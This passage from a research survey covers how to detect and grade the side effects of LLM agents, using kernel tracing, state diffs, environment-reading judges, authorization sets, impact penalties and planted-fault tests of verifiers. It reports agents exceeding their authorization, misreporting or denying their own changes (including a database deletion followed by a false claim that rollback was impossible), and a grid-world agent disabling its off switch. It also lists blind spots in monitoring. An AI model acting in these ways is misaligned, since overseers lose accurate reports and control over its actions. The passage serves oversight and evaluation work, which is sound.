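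A tool-call log can miss what other programs do in response to an agent's actions. In a test described in *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. An unrelated monitoring script already running on the machine then read the file and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a widely used logging tool for language-model applications, recorded the agent's actions but not the monitoring script's. A tracer in the operating system recovered the whole chain of events in all 30 repetitions of each configuration.

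Such tracers work because a program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Each request to the kernel is called a system call. eBPF, a Linux facility, runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. A tracer can use it to record the process, the time and the arguments without changing the agent. Zheng and colleagues also attach probes to the encryption library, where they can copy the agent's messages to and from the model as readable text.

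The measured slowdowns are small:

| Tracer | What it records | Workload | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, as Zheng and colleagues measured it | Model traffic, processes, files, connections | Reading a repository; writing code; compiling | 3.4%; 4.9%; 0.4% |
| AgentSight, as Bao and colleagues measured it | The same | Similar tasks on another machine | 4.5%; 2.5%; 1.7% |
| AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues | The same, plus labels that stay on files and connections | Same machine and tasks as the row above | 4.5%; 8.0%; 7.7% |
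| Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues | Processes and ordinary files | Starting programs and handling files, 1,000 times over | 0.2% to 3.5% |

These percentages are rough. The first three rows rest on three to five runs per task, and in one test, runs with AgentLoupe's labels switched off were 0.1% faster than runs with no tracer. Agent-Warden's 0.2% has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so there might be no real slowdown. It also records less, leaving out network traffic. Reading the results may take more work than collecting them. In one of AgentSight's tests, one build task produced 521 events, which the software merged into 37, and a team of six agents left 3,153 even after merging.

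Kernel tracing misses some activity too. Cui and colleagues list changes to memory-mapped files, which a program can make without the usual write requests, and operations through io_uring, a newer Linux interface for reading and writing in batches. Their tracer also misses signals that a program sends through the timing of its actions.

A firewall or proxy log has a line for each connection, with the time, the addresses and usually the amount of data. If another machine keeps the log, it's independent of the agent's machine, but it rarely shows which program made the connection. Encryption hides the contents, though probes on the encryption library can recover them for programs that use that library. The resulting log contains prompts, source code and possibly passwords, so somebody has to protect it.

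### Matching the records

The ROME team matched its firewall alerts to training episodes by timestamp. That only works if the machines' clocks agree, so it's worth recording the offset between them at the start of each run.

Timing alone is a weak way to link system events to a model's responses when several agents share a machine or a command runs for minutes. Zheng and colleagues look for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, but they also follow the tree of processes that the agent started and check whether a filename or address in the response reappears in a system call. The process tree connects a slow installation to the command that began it, even long after the time window has closed.

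Neither clue helps when the system's scheduler runs an agent's script an hour later. To handle this, Bao and colleagues attach a label to each exchange with the model. When a labelled process writes a file, the kernel tracer stores the label with the file, and a process that later opens the file inherits the label. In their test, they used the labels to trace a scheduled script's connection back to the exchange in which the agent had written the script.

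Labels can spread too far, though. If every process that reads a labeled file becomes labeled, and then labels whatever it writes, much of the activity on the machine may eventually count as the agent's work. Bao and colleagues limit this by starting a new label with each prompt, but they haven't measured how often their labels connect unrelated events or miss real links. Cui and colleagues label a parent process whenever a labeled child exits, even if the parent used nothing the child produced. They also keep file labels in memory, so the labels are lost when the machine restarts. A link between records is a reason to investigate, but it is weaker evidence than the records themselves.

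### Changes that have nothing to do with the agent

A machine changes constantly even when no agent is running. System logs grow, caches refresh and databases update their timestamps. If every difference counts as an effect of the run, nearly every run will raise an alarm, and people will stop reading the alarms.

One remedy is to find out what changes on its own. Khurdi set up five fresh copies of the database and ran identical actions on each. Only clock times differed, while identifiers and links between records stayed the same, so the comparison could ignore the timestamp columns and match rows by their keys. On an ordinary machine, a developer can get similar information by letting it idle without the agent, from the same start state and for the same length of time. Anything that changes during the idle run is probably background activity.

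*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* warns that two runs can end with the same database rows but have different logs of changes, because statements ran in a different order or one run repeated a harmless update. Sorting the final rows and comparing their hashes avoids this false alarm. The logs are still worth keeping because they record changes that a run made and then undid.

Each filter hides some of what the run did. Damage in an ignored column goes unnoticed, so the list should name individual fields and not whole tables. Keeping only events from the agent's process tree removes most of the noise in a trace, but it also removes events from a script the agent leaves for the scheduler to run later. Khurdi chose defaults that err towards raising an alarm, so if someone forgets to supply the list of ignored columns, more changes count as damage. Storing the unfiltered record and filtering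 a copy also helps, because a faulty filter can then be fixed without repeating the run.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Asking an agent what it did is much simpler than recording everything, but its report can be missing or wrong. Kaya and colleagues used a program to compare agents' final reports with the state diff in 739 runs that had caused damage. After correcting for accurate reports that the program had wrongly flagged, they found no usable account in 149 runs, about 20%. Of those, 123 had no report, nearly always because the agent had used up its 15 turns. At least 26 of the 616 written reports omitted or denied the change. The true number may be higher, because the program accepted any report that named a changed object and nobody reread the ones it passed.

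So most of the problem was omission, and these were small models with a tight limit, but stronger agents also give wrong accounts. Kaya and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted the production database of SaaStr's founder and then wrote that a rollback was impossible. The platform's rollback restored the data. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' accounts of failures and counted 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misdescribed its own actions and 213 (3.2%) in which it misdescribed the state of its environment. These percentages are shares of complaints, not of runs, because people mostly write about agents when something has gone wrong. Khurdi found runs in which the agent claimed to refuse a forbidden change that it had already made.

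STAGE-Claw (Liang et al.) measures how much a grader inflates an agent's score by accepting a description of changes in place of real ones. Its 40 tasks involve a computer's actual calendar, email, reminders, notes and files. Two models also ran on a version in which the agent only had to write out what the changes would be. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.78 with real changes and 66.71 with text, and Qwen3.5-Plus scored 59.74 and 64.57.

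The researchers attribute the gaps of 6.93 and 4.83 points to failures that the text does not show, but their breakdown of the 80 pairs of model and task supports this only partly. Seven pairs involved an execution failure and differed by 76.57 points on average. Their differences total about 536 points, more than the total of about 470 for all 80 pairs. Some of that could be luck, since there was only one run per task and a failed run might succeed the next time. The 13 pairs in which the agent finished but the real state was wrong or incomplete are better evidence. They differ by 14.05 points on average and contribute about 2.3 points to the average gap across all 80 pairs.

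In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus produced a good briefing on a company's competitors. It then saved the follow-up meetings as a calendar file and its notes as a text document, but added nothing to the user's calendar or notes application. A grader reading the output would still find every meeting in it.

### A judge that inspects the environment

Diffs and logs can fill thousands of lines, and someone has to decide which lines matter. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) gave that job to a language model that can inspect the environment after a run. It has read-only tools and a general definition of harm. The researchers compared it with a judge that reads only the trace and with one that can use both the trace and the environment. All three judges used the same underlying model.

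They used three test sets. OS-Harm has 150 recorded desktop sessions that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. The other two come from a collection called DecodingTrust and cover work with a file system and a web browser. There the researchers often kept the harm the same and changed how the agent brought it about, for example by using another folder or filename. Each column of the table gives the number of harmful runs caught:

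| Test set | Harmful runs | Trace judge | Environment judge | Either of the two | One judge with both sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 30 | 39 | 41 | 40 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 41 | 39 | 47 | 42 |

The benchmark's ready-made checks caught only 8 of the 44 file-system harms, mostly because each check looks for a particular file in a particular place, and the researchers had moved the file. The browser result arose because a click recorded in a trace may not show what it did, whereas the text of a shell command does.

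The gains came with more false alarms. Among 86 OS-Harm sessions labelled harmless, the trace judge flagged 6, the environment judge 14, and the two together 15. Some of these may be real harm, because the labellers worked from the traces and could have missed damage visible only in the environment. The environment judge also gave no verdict on 26 of 75 browser runs, none of them harmful.

Its misses suggest what to record and when. In one run an agent had deleted documents, and the judge couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. A snapshot of the start state would have shown the difference. In another, the harm hadn't yet taken effect when the judge looked, so a second, later inspection might have caught it. In most of the cases that only the trace judge caught, the agent had gone along with a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged.

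A single judge given both the trace and the environment did worse than two separate judges. Having the trace led the judge to investigate less. On OS-Harm, it made 12.6 tool calls per session, compared with 24.1 for the judge that had only the environment. The trace can also mislead a judge. Setia and colleagues kept an agent's actions and their results identical and changed only the wording of the task. When the prompt asked for a report confirming compliance, the trace judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs. When the prompt also said that the work was authorized, it caught the harm in 1 of 6. The environment judge caught all six both times. Six runs are too few to rule out chance, but the drop fits the trace judge's written reasons, which often excused harm as routine or as following instructions.

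Most of these tests involve attacks or harmful requests. Only two file-system cases, which are closer to the stray web server, have an innocent-sounding instruction whose side effect does the damage. The trace judge missed both, and the environment judge caught one. The method is slow and fairly expensive, at about 51 cents per session with GPT-4.1. The researchers recommend running it once over a set of tests to find kinds of harm that existing checks miss, then writing cheap fixed checks for them.

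### The inventory for the date library

For the run that fixed the 29 February bug, suppose the maintainer had taken a snapshot of the whole disk and switched on a kernel tracer first. The finished inventory might look like this:

| Channel | What the run did | Evidence | Duration and reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and databases | Changed six lines; installed fourteen packages; cached 900 megabytes; touched no database | File diff, package list | Lasts until someone removes it; the snapshot restores everything |
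| Agent memory | Saved a note on how to run the tests | File diff of the agent's own directory | Later sessions will load it; deleting it now undoes it fully |
| Processes | Left the documentation server running | Process log, list of running processes | Runs until someone stops it or the machine restarts |
| Network traffic | Downloaded packages; sent the bug report and parts of the code to the model's provider | Connection log with program names | The downloads are over; the maintainer can't take back the code |
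| Messages to people | None found | No mail or chat tool in the trace, no unexplained connections | Nothing to reverse |
| Calls to outside services | Requested files from the package index | Connection log; the index's own records | The index may keep its records indefinitely |

The file diff would have been longer at first. An idle run of the same length would have shown which of the extra changes came from system logs and caches. The process tree would have connected the server to the command that started it, and the package files to the installation command, even though the installation took longer than any reasonable time window.

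The memory note didn't come up when the task was only about six lines and a test suite, because the note is outside the project folder. If it names the wrong test command, it may cause problems for the next bug fix. The traffic to the model's provider is easy to overlook because the agent can't work without it, so a filter for background activity might well remove it. That traffic belongs in the record even if the maintainer has no objection to it. The "none found" entry in the row for messages depends on the connection log being complete. If the tracer had covered only processes and files, as Agent-Warden does, the entry should be "unknown".

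## Deciding which effects were permitted

The maintainer of the date library asked for a fix to the 29 February bug. The inventory of the run also lists fourteen packages, a web server and a note in the agent's memory, none of which the maintainer mentioned. Most maintainers would object to the server, but they might disagree about the note. A grader has to turn opinions like these into a rule that always gives the same verdict on the same effect.

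There are two main kinds of rule for deciding which effects were permitted. An authorization set lists the writes that the request permits, and every other write counts as unauthorized. An impact penalty lowers an agent's score in proportion to how much the agent changed its surroundings, whatever the task was.

### Listing the permitted writes

SABENCH, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, uses authorization sets to grade agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets. A program goes through the trace and picks out the successful writes. It records each one as a tool, an action, a target, the fields that changed and whether the write reaches anyone outside the organization. The unauthorized writes, which the paper calls collateral damage, are

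$$U(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

Here $W(\tau)$ is the set of successful writes in the trace $\tau$, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ holds the writes that the request permits, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ holds the minor bookkeeping writes that come with them. The only implicit permission in SABENCH lets an agent mark a message as read if it also replies to, forwards, archives, deletes or moves that message.

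Suppose a team holds a review every Wednesday, and a user asks the agent to cancel the one on 22 April. The agent cancels that meeting and then cancels the whole series. The sets are

$$W = \{\text{cancel 22 April},\ \text{cancel series}\}, \quad A_{\text{explicit}} = \{\text{cancel 22 April}\}, \quad A_{\text{implicit}} = \varnothing$$

so $U$ contains the cancellation of the series. The program separately replays both writes on a copy of the original calendar and checks the goal, which is that the 22 April meeting is gone. The run therefore completes the task and also contains an unauthorized write.

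The formula ignores reads and failed attempts. It also misses some repetition, because $W$ is a set. If the agent sends a customer the permitted reply twice, the two replies become one entry in $W$, and subtracting the authorization set removes it. A grader can catch duplicates like the repeated payment request Abrich found in AppWorld only by counting how often each permitted write occurred.

### Unauthorized writes in SABENCH

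The researchers made 201 tasks from 47 templates and ran 11 models once on each task, for a total of 2,211 runs. Every task contains one of four traps:

| Trap | Example of a request | Unauthorized write | Share of runs with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's email about the Q3 plan, when two emails fit | Forwarding one of them without asking | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer's email about an outage | Also commenting on the linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
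| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request for a packet, when a similar email has arrived from someone else | Replying to the wrong email | 7.8% |
| Cascade | Move a review that has guests from other companies | Sending the guests new invitations | 6.5% |

Unauthorized writes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of runs that satisfied the goal. The second figure is misleading because all 495 ambiguous runs count as satisfying the goal, including the 192 in which the agent guessed instead of asking. In an ambiguous task, the agent is supposed to ask before it writes anything, so the authorization set is empty and the goal check has no conditions, which means it always passes.

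Those 192 runs make up about three quarters of the 252 "successful" runs with an unauthorized write. On the 156 clear tasks, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) had one, which is the fairer estimate of how often an agent in SABENCH finished the job and did something extra. In another 85 runs of clear tasks, the agent made an unauthorized write and also failed the goal, for example by answering the wrong email, so an ordinary goal check would already reject those runs.

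The tasks also vary in what surrounds the target. An independent target has few related records. A dependent one belongs to a series, a thread or a group of tickets. Some targets have recipients outside the organization, and others have related records in a second tool. The researchers report about twice as many unauthorized writes for dependent and cross-tool targets as for the other two kinds. Separating the ambiguous tasks from the rest gives a different picture:

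| Surroundings | All tasks | Ambiguous tasks | Clear tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Dependent | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Outside recipients | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Cross-tool | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

The difference disappears on clear tasks. Related records seem to matter mainly because they make agents more likely to guess when a request is ambiguous. This explanation is uncertain because the ambiguous tasks come from only 11 templates.

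The models made unauthorized writes in 5.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 25.9% (Qwen 3.5 Plus) of runs, and their success rates predicted this poorly. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 satisfied the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized writes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorized writes but also asked the most needless questions, on 17.3% of clear tasks.

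All of these models now have successors, but newer models still overstep. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on AuthorizationBench. The benchmark's 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. The agents did something forbidden in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Both benchmarks deliberately include temptations to overstep, so neither figure estimates how often agents do so in ordinary work.

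### What a request implies

One SABENCH task asks the agent to respond to a client's complaint about a slow service. The complaint is in the inbox, and the ticket system has an open ticket about the same problem. Four of the eleven models replied to the client and also commented on the ticket. SABENCH counts the comment as unauthorized, though a colleague given the same instruction might well have added it, and some managers would expect them to.

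The researchers asked three annotators to judge whether to allow each of 106 writes, without showing them the benchmark's results. The annotators reached no clear majority on 28 writes. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times. In the remaining six cases, the benchmark flagged a write that the majority would have allowed. The benchmark is therefore somewhat strict, and about a quarter of the writes may have no right answer.

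Loosening the rule for which writes are permitted changes the totals more than the comparisons between models. When the researchers permitted every extra write to an object that the request covered, the share of runs with an unauthorized write fell from 15.2% to 13.3%. When they counted only writes that people outside the organization could see, the share fell to 7.6%. The rankings of the models under these two rules correlated with the original ranking at 0.96 and 0.83. Some doubt about the rule is therefore acceptable when choosing between models, but not when estimating an absolute rate.

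The same problem arises when agents read data. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that look up private data. For example, a banking assistant asked for an account balance needs only one lookup, but it may also fetch the transaction history. The benchmark permits only the smallest set of lookups that satisfies the literal request. All seven models exceeded it, by about 0.7 calls per request on average. They made almost no extra calls when requests were precise, but about 2.7 times as many calls as necessary when requests were vague.

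People judged 340 of these extra calls. They did not want 71.2%, wanted 11.8% and were neutral about the rest. They did not want 93.3% of the calls made for precise requests, but only 63.9% of those made for vague ones. The paper distinguishes between what the words literally require, what the particular user would like and what an organization's rules allow. For example, a hospital might forbid a lookup that the patient would have welcomed. An authorization set can encode any of these, but it has to be clear which one.

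An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can infer its limits should keep the authorization set out of the prompt. Stating the limits there can stop the agent from overstepping, but the test then can't show whether the agent would have inferred them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agent Claude Code on 76 tasks, each in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. With GLM-4.6 as the underlying model, the agent overstepped in none of the runs with the explanation and in 17.1% of those without it. Two other models showed similar increases. The researchers chose these tasks by hand, and in a broader set the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

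Another remedy is to have the agent ask before it acts. On 115 SABENCH tasks, the researchers told three models to stop and ask before any external write or any write to an object the user hadn't named. Unauthorized writes fell by 52% to 71%, and goal completion fell by 13 to 17 points. The 45 ambiguous tasks in this test always count as successes, so the whole loss comes from the 70 clear ones, where completion fell by 21 to 27 points. Some of the loss occurred because the test had no simulated user to answer the models' questions. A milder instruction, to list all intended writes before making them, lowered goal completion by at most 7 points but clearly helped only one model.

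AuthorizationBench has a simulated user, who answers questions and turns down forbidden proposals. Agents that asked before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. Asking may not explain the difference, because more careful agents may both ask more and overstep less.

Questions also take people's time. Software practitioners interviewed or surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) monitored agents more or less closely depending partly on time and fatigue. They cared whether an action was allowed, whether it matched what they had wanted, and whether they could undo it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer only one alternative to constant permission requests, which is to let another AI system decide. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI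 Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines a third option, in which people without a software background write standing rules in plain language. Such rules could also help an evaluator, because they record what a user permits before anyone has seen what the agent did.

### Cheaper ways to draw the boundary

Someone has to write an authorization set for every task, although templates reduce the work. In SABENCH, each template fixes the permitted writes for four or five tasks. Writing these sets is manageable for a calendar, which has only five kinds of write, but much harder for a command line.

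AuthorizationBench lists forbidden actions instead of permitted ones, with at least one for each task. A language model judges whether the agent took any of them, and a human annotator agreed with 97% of these verdicts in a sample of 100 runs. This method misses any violation that nobody listed, however serious, whereas a list of permitted writes flags every unlisted write, even a harmless one. Qu and colleagues also check for forbidden actions, and they acknowledge that this works only where someone can define the boundary before the run.

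A third approach puts the labels on the tools. In Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), *Small agents should know what their tools do*, each tool declares which records it reads and writes, whether repeating a call makes a difference, and which of four kinds of effect it has. It may only calculate, only read, make a change that someone can correct later, or do something irrevocable such as sending an email or paying. A program then checks every trace against three general rules:

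1. The user must confirm an irrevocable action before the agent takes it.
2. The agent must not repeat a write if repeating it would have a further effect.
3. The agent must read a record before changing it.

Nobody has to label individual tasks, and the second rule catches the duplicate reply that SABENCH's formula misses. However, the rules don't depend on what the user asked for, so an agent that reads the wrong meeting and then moves it has followed all three. The declarations are also only useful for tools with a narrow purpose. A calendar function can declare that it changes one event, but a tool that runs any shell command would have to declare that it might change anything.

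### Penalizing impact

Work on impact penalties began before language-model agents, with robots and game-playing programs in mind. The motive was the problem that Amodei and colleagues described, that a designer can't list every vase a robot might knock over. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

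$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

where $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward for the task, $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, and $b_t$ is a baseline state for comparison. The function $d$ measures how far the two states are apart, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Whoever uses the method has to choose $d$, $b_t$ and $\lambda$.

Relative reachability, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measures how many options a change removes. Let $N$ be the number of steps from state $s$ to state $x$ and $\gamma$ a number up to 1. The reachability of $x$ from $s$ is the expected value of $\gamma^{N}$ on the best route. It is 1 if the system is already in $x$ and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

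$$d_{RR}(s;b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(b;x) - R(s;x),\ 0\big)$$

Here $R(b;x)$ is the reachability of $x$ from the baseline, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states.

Suppose an agent has to get an old folder out of the way. The folder can be in place, in the trash or gone for good, and every possible move between these takes one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reachabilities are

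| Starting from | To "in place" | To "in the trash" | To "gone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place (the baseline) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| In the trash | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Gone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty for moving the folder to the trash is $(0.1 + 0 + 0)/3 \approx 0.03$. The penalty for permanently deleting it is $(1 + 0.9 + 0)/3 \approx 0.63$, which is 19 times as large, without anyone having to specify that deletion is worse.

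Attainable utility preservation, by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which need not be related to the task. For each goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect on that goal if it took action $a$ now and then pursued the goal. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent receives

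$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the two auxiliary goals are to use the folder's contents and to store new data. If the agent does nothing, both values are 10. Moving the folder to the trash changes them to 9 and 10. Permanently deleting it reduces the first to 0 and, by freeing some space, raises the second to 12. If the task reward is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the agent receives $1 - 0.5 \times 1/20 = 0.975$ for using the trash and $1 - 0.5 \times 12/20 = 0.7$ for permanent deletion.

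The freed space adds to the penalty even though it's an improvement, because Turner and colleagues deliberately penalize gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to achieve almost anything, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In their experiments, the agent penalized only for losses did disable the switch.

### The choice of baseline

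Both measures depend heavily on what the agent's actions are compared with. Researchers have mainly considered three baselines:

| Baseline | Comparison | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the run | Preventing changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing the task after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Leaving a mess, because cleaning up earns nothing |

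Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first two problems in small grid worlds, where an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. Agents whose penalty used the starting state as its baseline took the sushi off the belt, because that state could not be restored once the sushi was eaten. In another, a vase would break at the end of a belt, and the agent earned a reward for rescuing it. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, as it would have if the agent had done nothing.

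Stepwise inaction solves both problems, but the program also has to simulate what would happen after each action, because a vase that the agent puts on the belt is still whole one step later. With this simulation added, attainable utility preservation passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, and five randomly chosen auxiliary goals were enough for good behaviour in one of the grid worlds. These results show that the choice of baseline matters, but the worlds had a handful of objects and the best agents had perfect models of them.

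The table's last problem comes from an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss. An agent goes shopping and leaves the front door open, and the wind knocks over a vase. Under stepwise inaction, the agent receives the full penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Similarly, the agent would receive a penalty for starting the documentation server, and stopping the server would not reduce it. If the measure also counts gains, stopping the server might add a second penalty.

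A state diff uses the starting state as its baseline, and a comparison with an idle run uses inaction. Both baselines are harmless as long as they only describe a run, but they create odd incentives once an agent's reward depends on them.

### Known failures, and work with language models

Even with a good baseline, a general penalty doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the total mass of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, doesn't help, because a high value makes the controller shut down the plant and a low one allows the poison. The designer could assign a value to each kind of waste, but the general penalty was supposed to make such a list unnecessary.

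Doing nothing isn't always safe. A driver who does nothing crashes, and an agent that stops halfway through a database migration may leave the data unusable. There may also be only a narrow range of penalty weights $\lambda$ between those that stop the agent from ever acting and those that hardly restrain it. Lindner and colleagues point out that a developer who lowers $\lambda$ in fixed steps might skip that range.

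Side-effect measures are also hard to calculate for computer work. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a hundred files that can each be present or absent already have $2^{100}$ states. Attainable utility preservation avoids the full comparison, but it still requires estimating how well an agent could achieve each auxiliary goal after every possible command.

Later work with language models has kept parts of the idea but avoided this calculation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty, but replaces the values $Q_i$ with scores from separate overseers, such as smaller models, and adjusts $\lambda$ as the agent works. Whether an unforeseen effect is penalized at all then depends on the overseers. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates how much control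 an agent has over its future, a related quantity, but uses it to evaluate agents' abilities rather than to penalize side effects.

### Both methods on the date library

Applied to the inventory, with one invented deletion added for comparison, the two methods disagree about most of the effects:

| Effect | Authorization set | Penalty for lost options |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the eleven packages in use | Permitted, if the set covers what the tests need | Very small |
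| Installing the three unused packages | Unauthorized under the same rule | Very small |
| Leaving the web server running | Unauthorized | Very small, since one command stops it |
| Sending code to the model's provider | Permitted, if someone remembered to list it | Large, since nobody can take it back |
| Deleting an unrelated folder for good (invented) | Unauthorized | Large |

The penalty would flag the folder's deletion even if the evaluator had only a list of forbidden actions and had never thought of that folder. But it is far larger for the traffic to the provider, which the agent can't work without, than for the stray server. It would be just as large for sending the same code to a stranger, because the maintainer can't recall the data in either case. The two recipients differ in what the maintainer agreed to, which no measurement of the machine would show.

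Neither method removes disagreement about what a request implies, but an authorization set makes it visible, because two maintainers can read the same line and argue about it. Few users would notice the disagreement under a penalty, where it is hidden in the choice of baseline, auxiliary goals and $\lambda$.

For most agents that do office or software work, an authorization set is therefore the better basis for a verdict. It works best when the evaluator can mark each effect as permitted, unauthorized or undecided. The evaluator can then report the rate of unauthorized effects twice, counting the undecided ones first as permitted and then as unauthorized, and use reversibility to choose which undecided effects to examine first. The memory note can wait because it is quick to delete, but somebody should decide whether it was permitted before the next session loads it.

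## Testing the checker with planted side effects

Even after someone has decided which effects a task permits, the verifier that enforces the decision may have gaps. For instance, the duplicate payment request in AppWorld passes all four of its task's tests. One way to find such gaps is to deliberately add a side effect to a correct run and grade the result.

Testing a checker with planted side effects is a form of mutation testing, in which software engineers put small faults into a program to see whether its test suite detects them. Abrich adapted the method to audit AppWorld and WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow. Abrich's version puts the faults into a correct run instead of a program and checks whether the verifier detects them.

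### The procedure

1. Reset the environment and replay a run that is known to be correct. If the verifier rejects it, drop the task.
2. Change one thing in the list of actions, for example by repeating the last write or filling in a field that nobody mentioned.
3. Execute the edited run from a fresh start state, through the same interface that an agent would use.
4. Before grading, inspect the saved data with separate code to confirm that the extra change is there.
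5. Call the unmodified verifier.
6. If the edited run passes, repair a copy of the verifier. The copy should reject the edited run and still accept the correct one.

The inspection before grading matters because many repeated actions change nothing. If an agent follows the same musician twice, the database may look the same as if it had followed them once, and a verifier would be right to pass the run. Abrich counts a pass as a confirmed false positive only if the inspection finds the planted change. If the inspection shows a correct outcome, the edit was harmless. If the inspection is inconclusive, the pass stays unconfirmed.

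The method needs start states that can be reset, a reference solution that the verifier accepts, and actions that a program can edit and replay. The verifier has to be deterministic, and the tester must be able to access the saved data without going through the verifier's checks. The verifier's expected values must also stay fixed during the test. Abrich learned this from an earlier version of the audit, in which the code that filled in ServiceNow's hardware form shared a configuration object with the verifier and overwrote the expected serial number. Nine runs that should have failed on their serial numbers passed, and Abrich withdrew them.

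The method is useful only for verifiers that read at least some of the environment's state, which rules out the date library's test suite.

### The duplicate payment request in AppWorld

Abrich tested 48 AppWorld tasks (three variants of each of 16 templates). The only kind of side effect planted was a repeat of the reference solution's last write. The inspection compared AppWorld's database write counters with those from the correct run to see whether the repeat had done anything.

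| Effect of the repeated write | Templates | Edited runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional write counted | 11 | 33 | All passed, unconfirmed |
| Additional write, tests notice | 3 | 9 | All rejected |
| Additional write, tests don't notice | 2 | 6 | All passed, confirmed false positives |

So only five templates could reveal this kind of gap, and two of them did. In one, the agent has to queue songs. The tests compare the queue with the expected songs as sets, so they don't detect when a song is queued twice.

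The other template has the agent send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. Suppose Ana and Ben each owe 18 dollars and Cho owes 24 (the names and amounts are invented). The correct run creates three requests, and the edited run creates a fourth:

$$N = [(\text{Ana}, 18),\ (\text{Ben}, 18),\ (\text{Cho}, 24),\ (\text{Cho}, 24)]$$

Cho now has two requests and an extra notification. The tests check which tables changed, and new payment requests are supposed to appear in that table. They check that nobody edited or deleted an older request, which is also true. Then they put the new requests into a dictionary, a data structure that holds one value for each key, with the receiver as the key:

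$$D = \{\text{Ana}: 18,\ \text{Ben}: 18,\ \text{Cho}: 24\}$$

The second request to Cho overwrites the first with the same amount, so $D$ matches the expected result in the tests. The verifier drops the duplicate while preparing the data, before it compares anything.

Abrich's repair adds one assertion, which requires exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money. Here that means three new requests, so $N$, which has four, fails. The dictionary comparison is still necessary, because two requests to Cho and none to Ana would also make three. For the song queue, the added assertion requires the queue to grow by the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six edited runs and passed all six correct ones. AppWorld's guide for task authors recommends count checks like these.

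A repaired test can also wrongly reject good work. Abrich had 17 earlier runs by real agents on four of the six affected tasks. The original tests had passed 13 of them, and the repaired tests passed the same 13. One of those runs also started playing music, which nobody had requested. The original tests missed it, and so did the repaired ones, because a count assertion catches only the kind of side effect it was written for.

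AppWorld's tests did much better on incomplete or incorrect work, rejecting all 168 runs in which Abrich planted missing writes, wrong values or false claims of success. The contrast comes partly from the method, because Abrich read the tests before writing the edits and could aim at weak spots. Variants of the same template nearly always got the same verdict, so the six false positives are closer to two findings than six. Since the only unrequested change was a repeat of the last write, the audit doesn't measure how AppWorld's tests handle other side effects.

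### The lost flag in WorkArena

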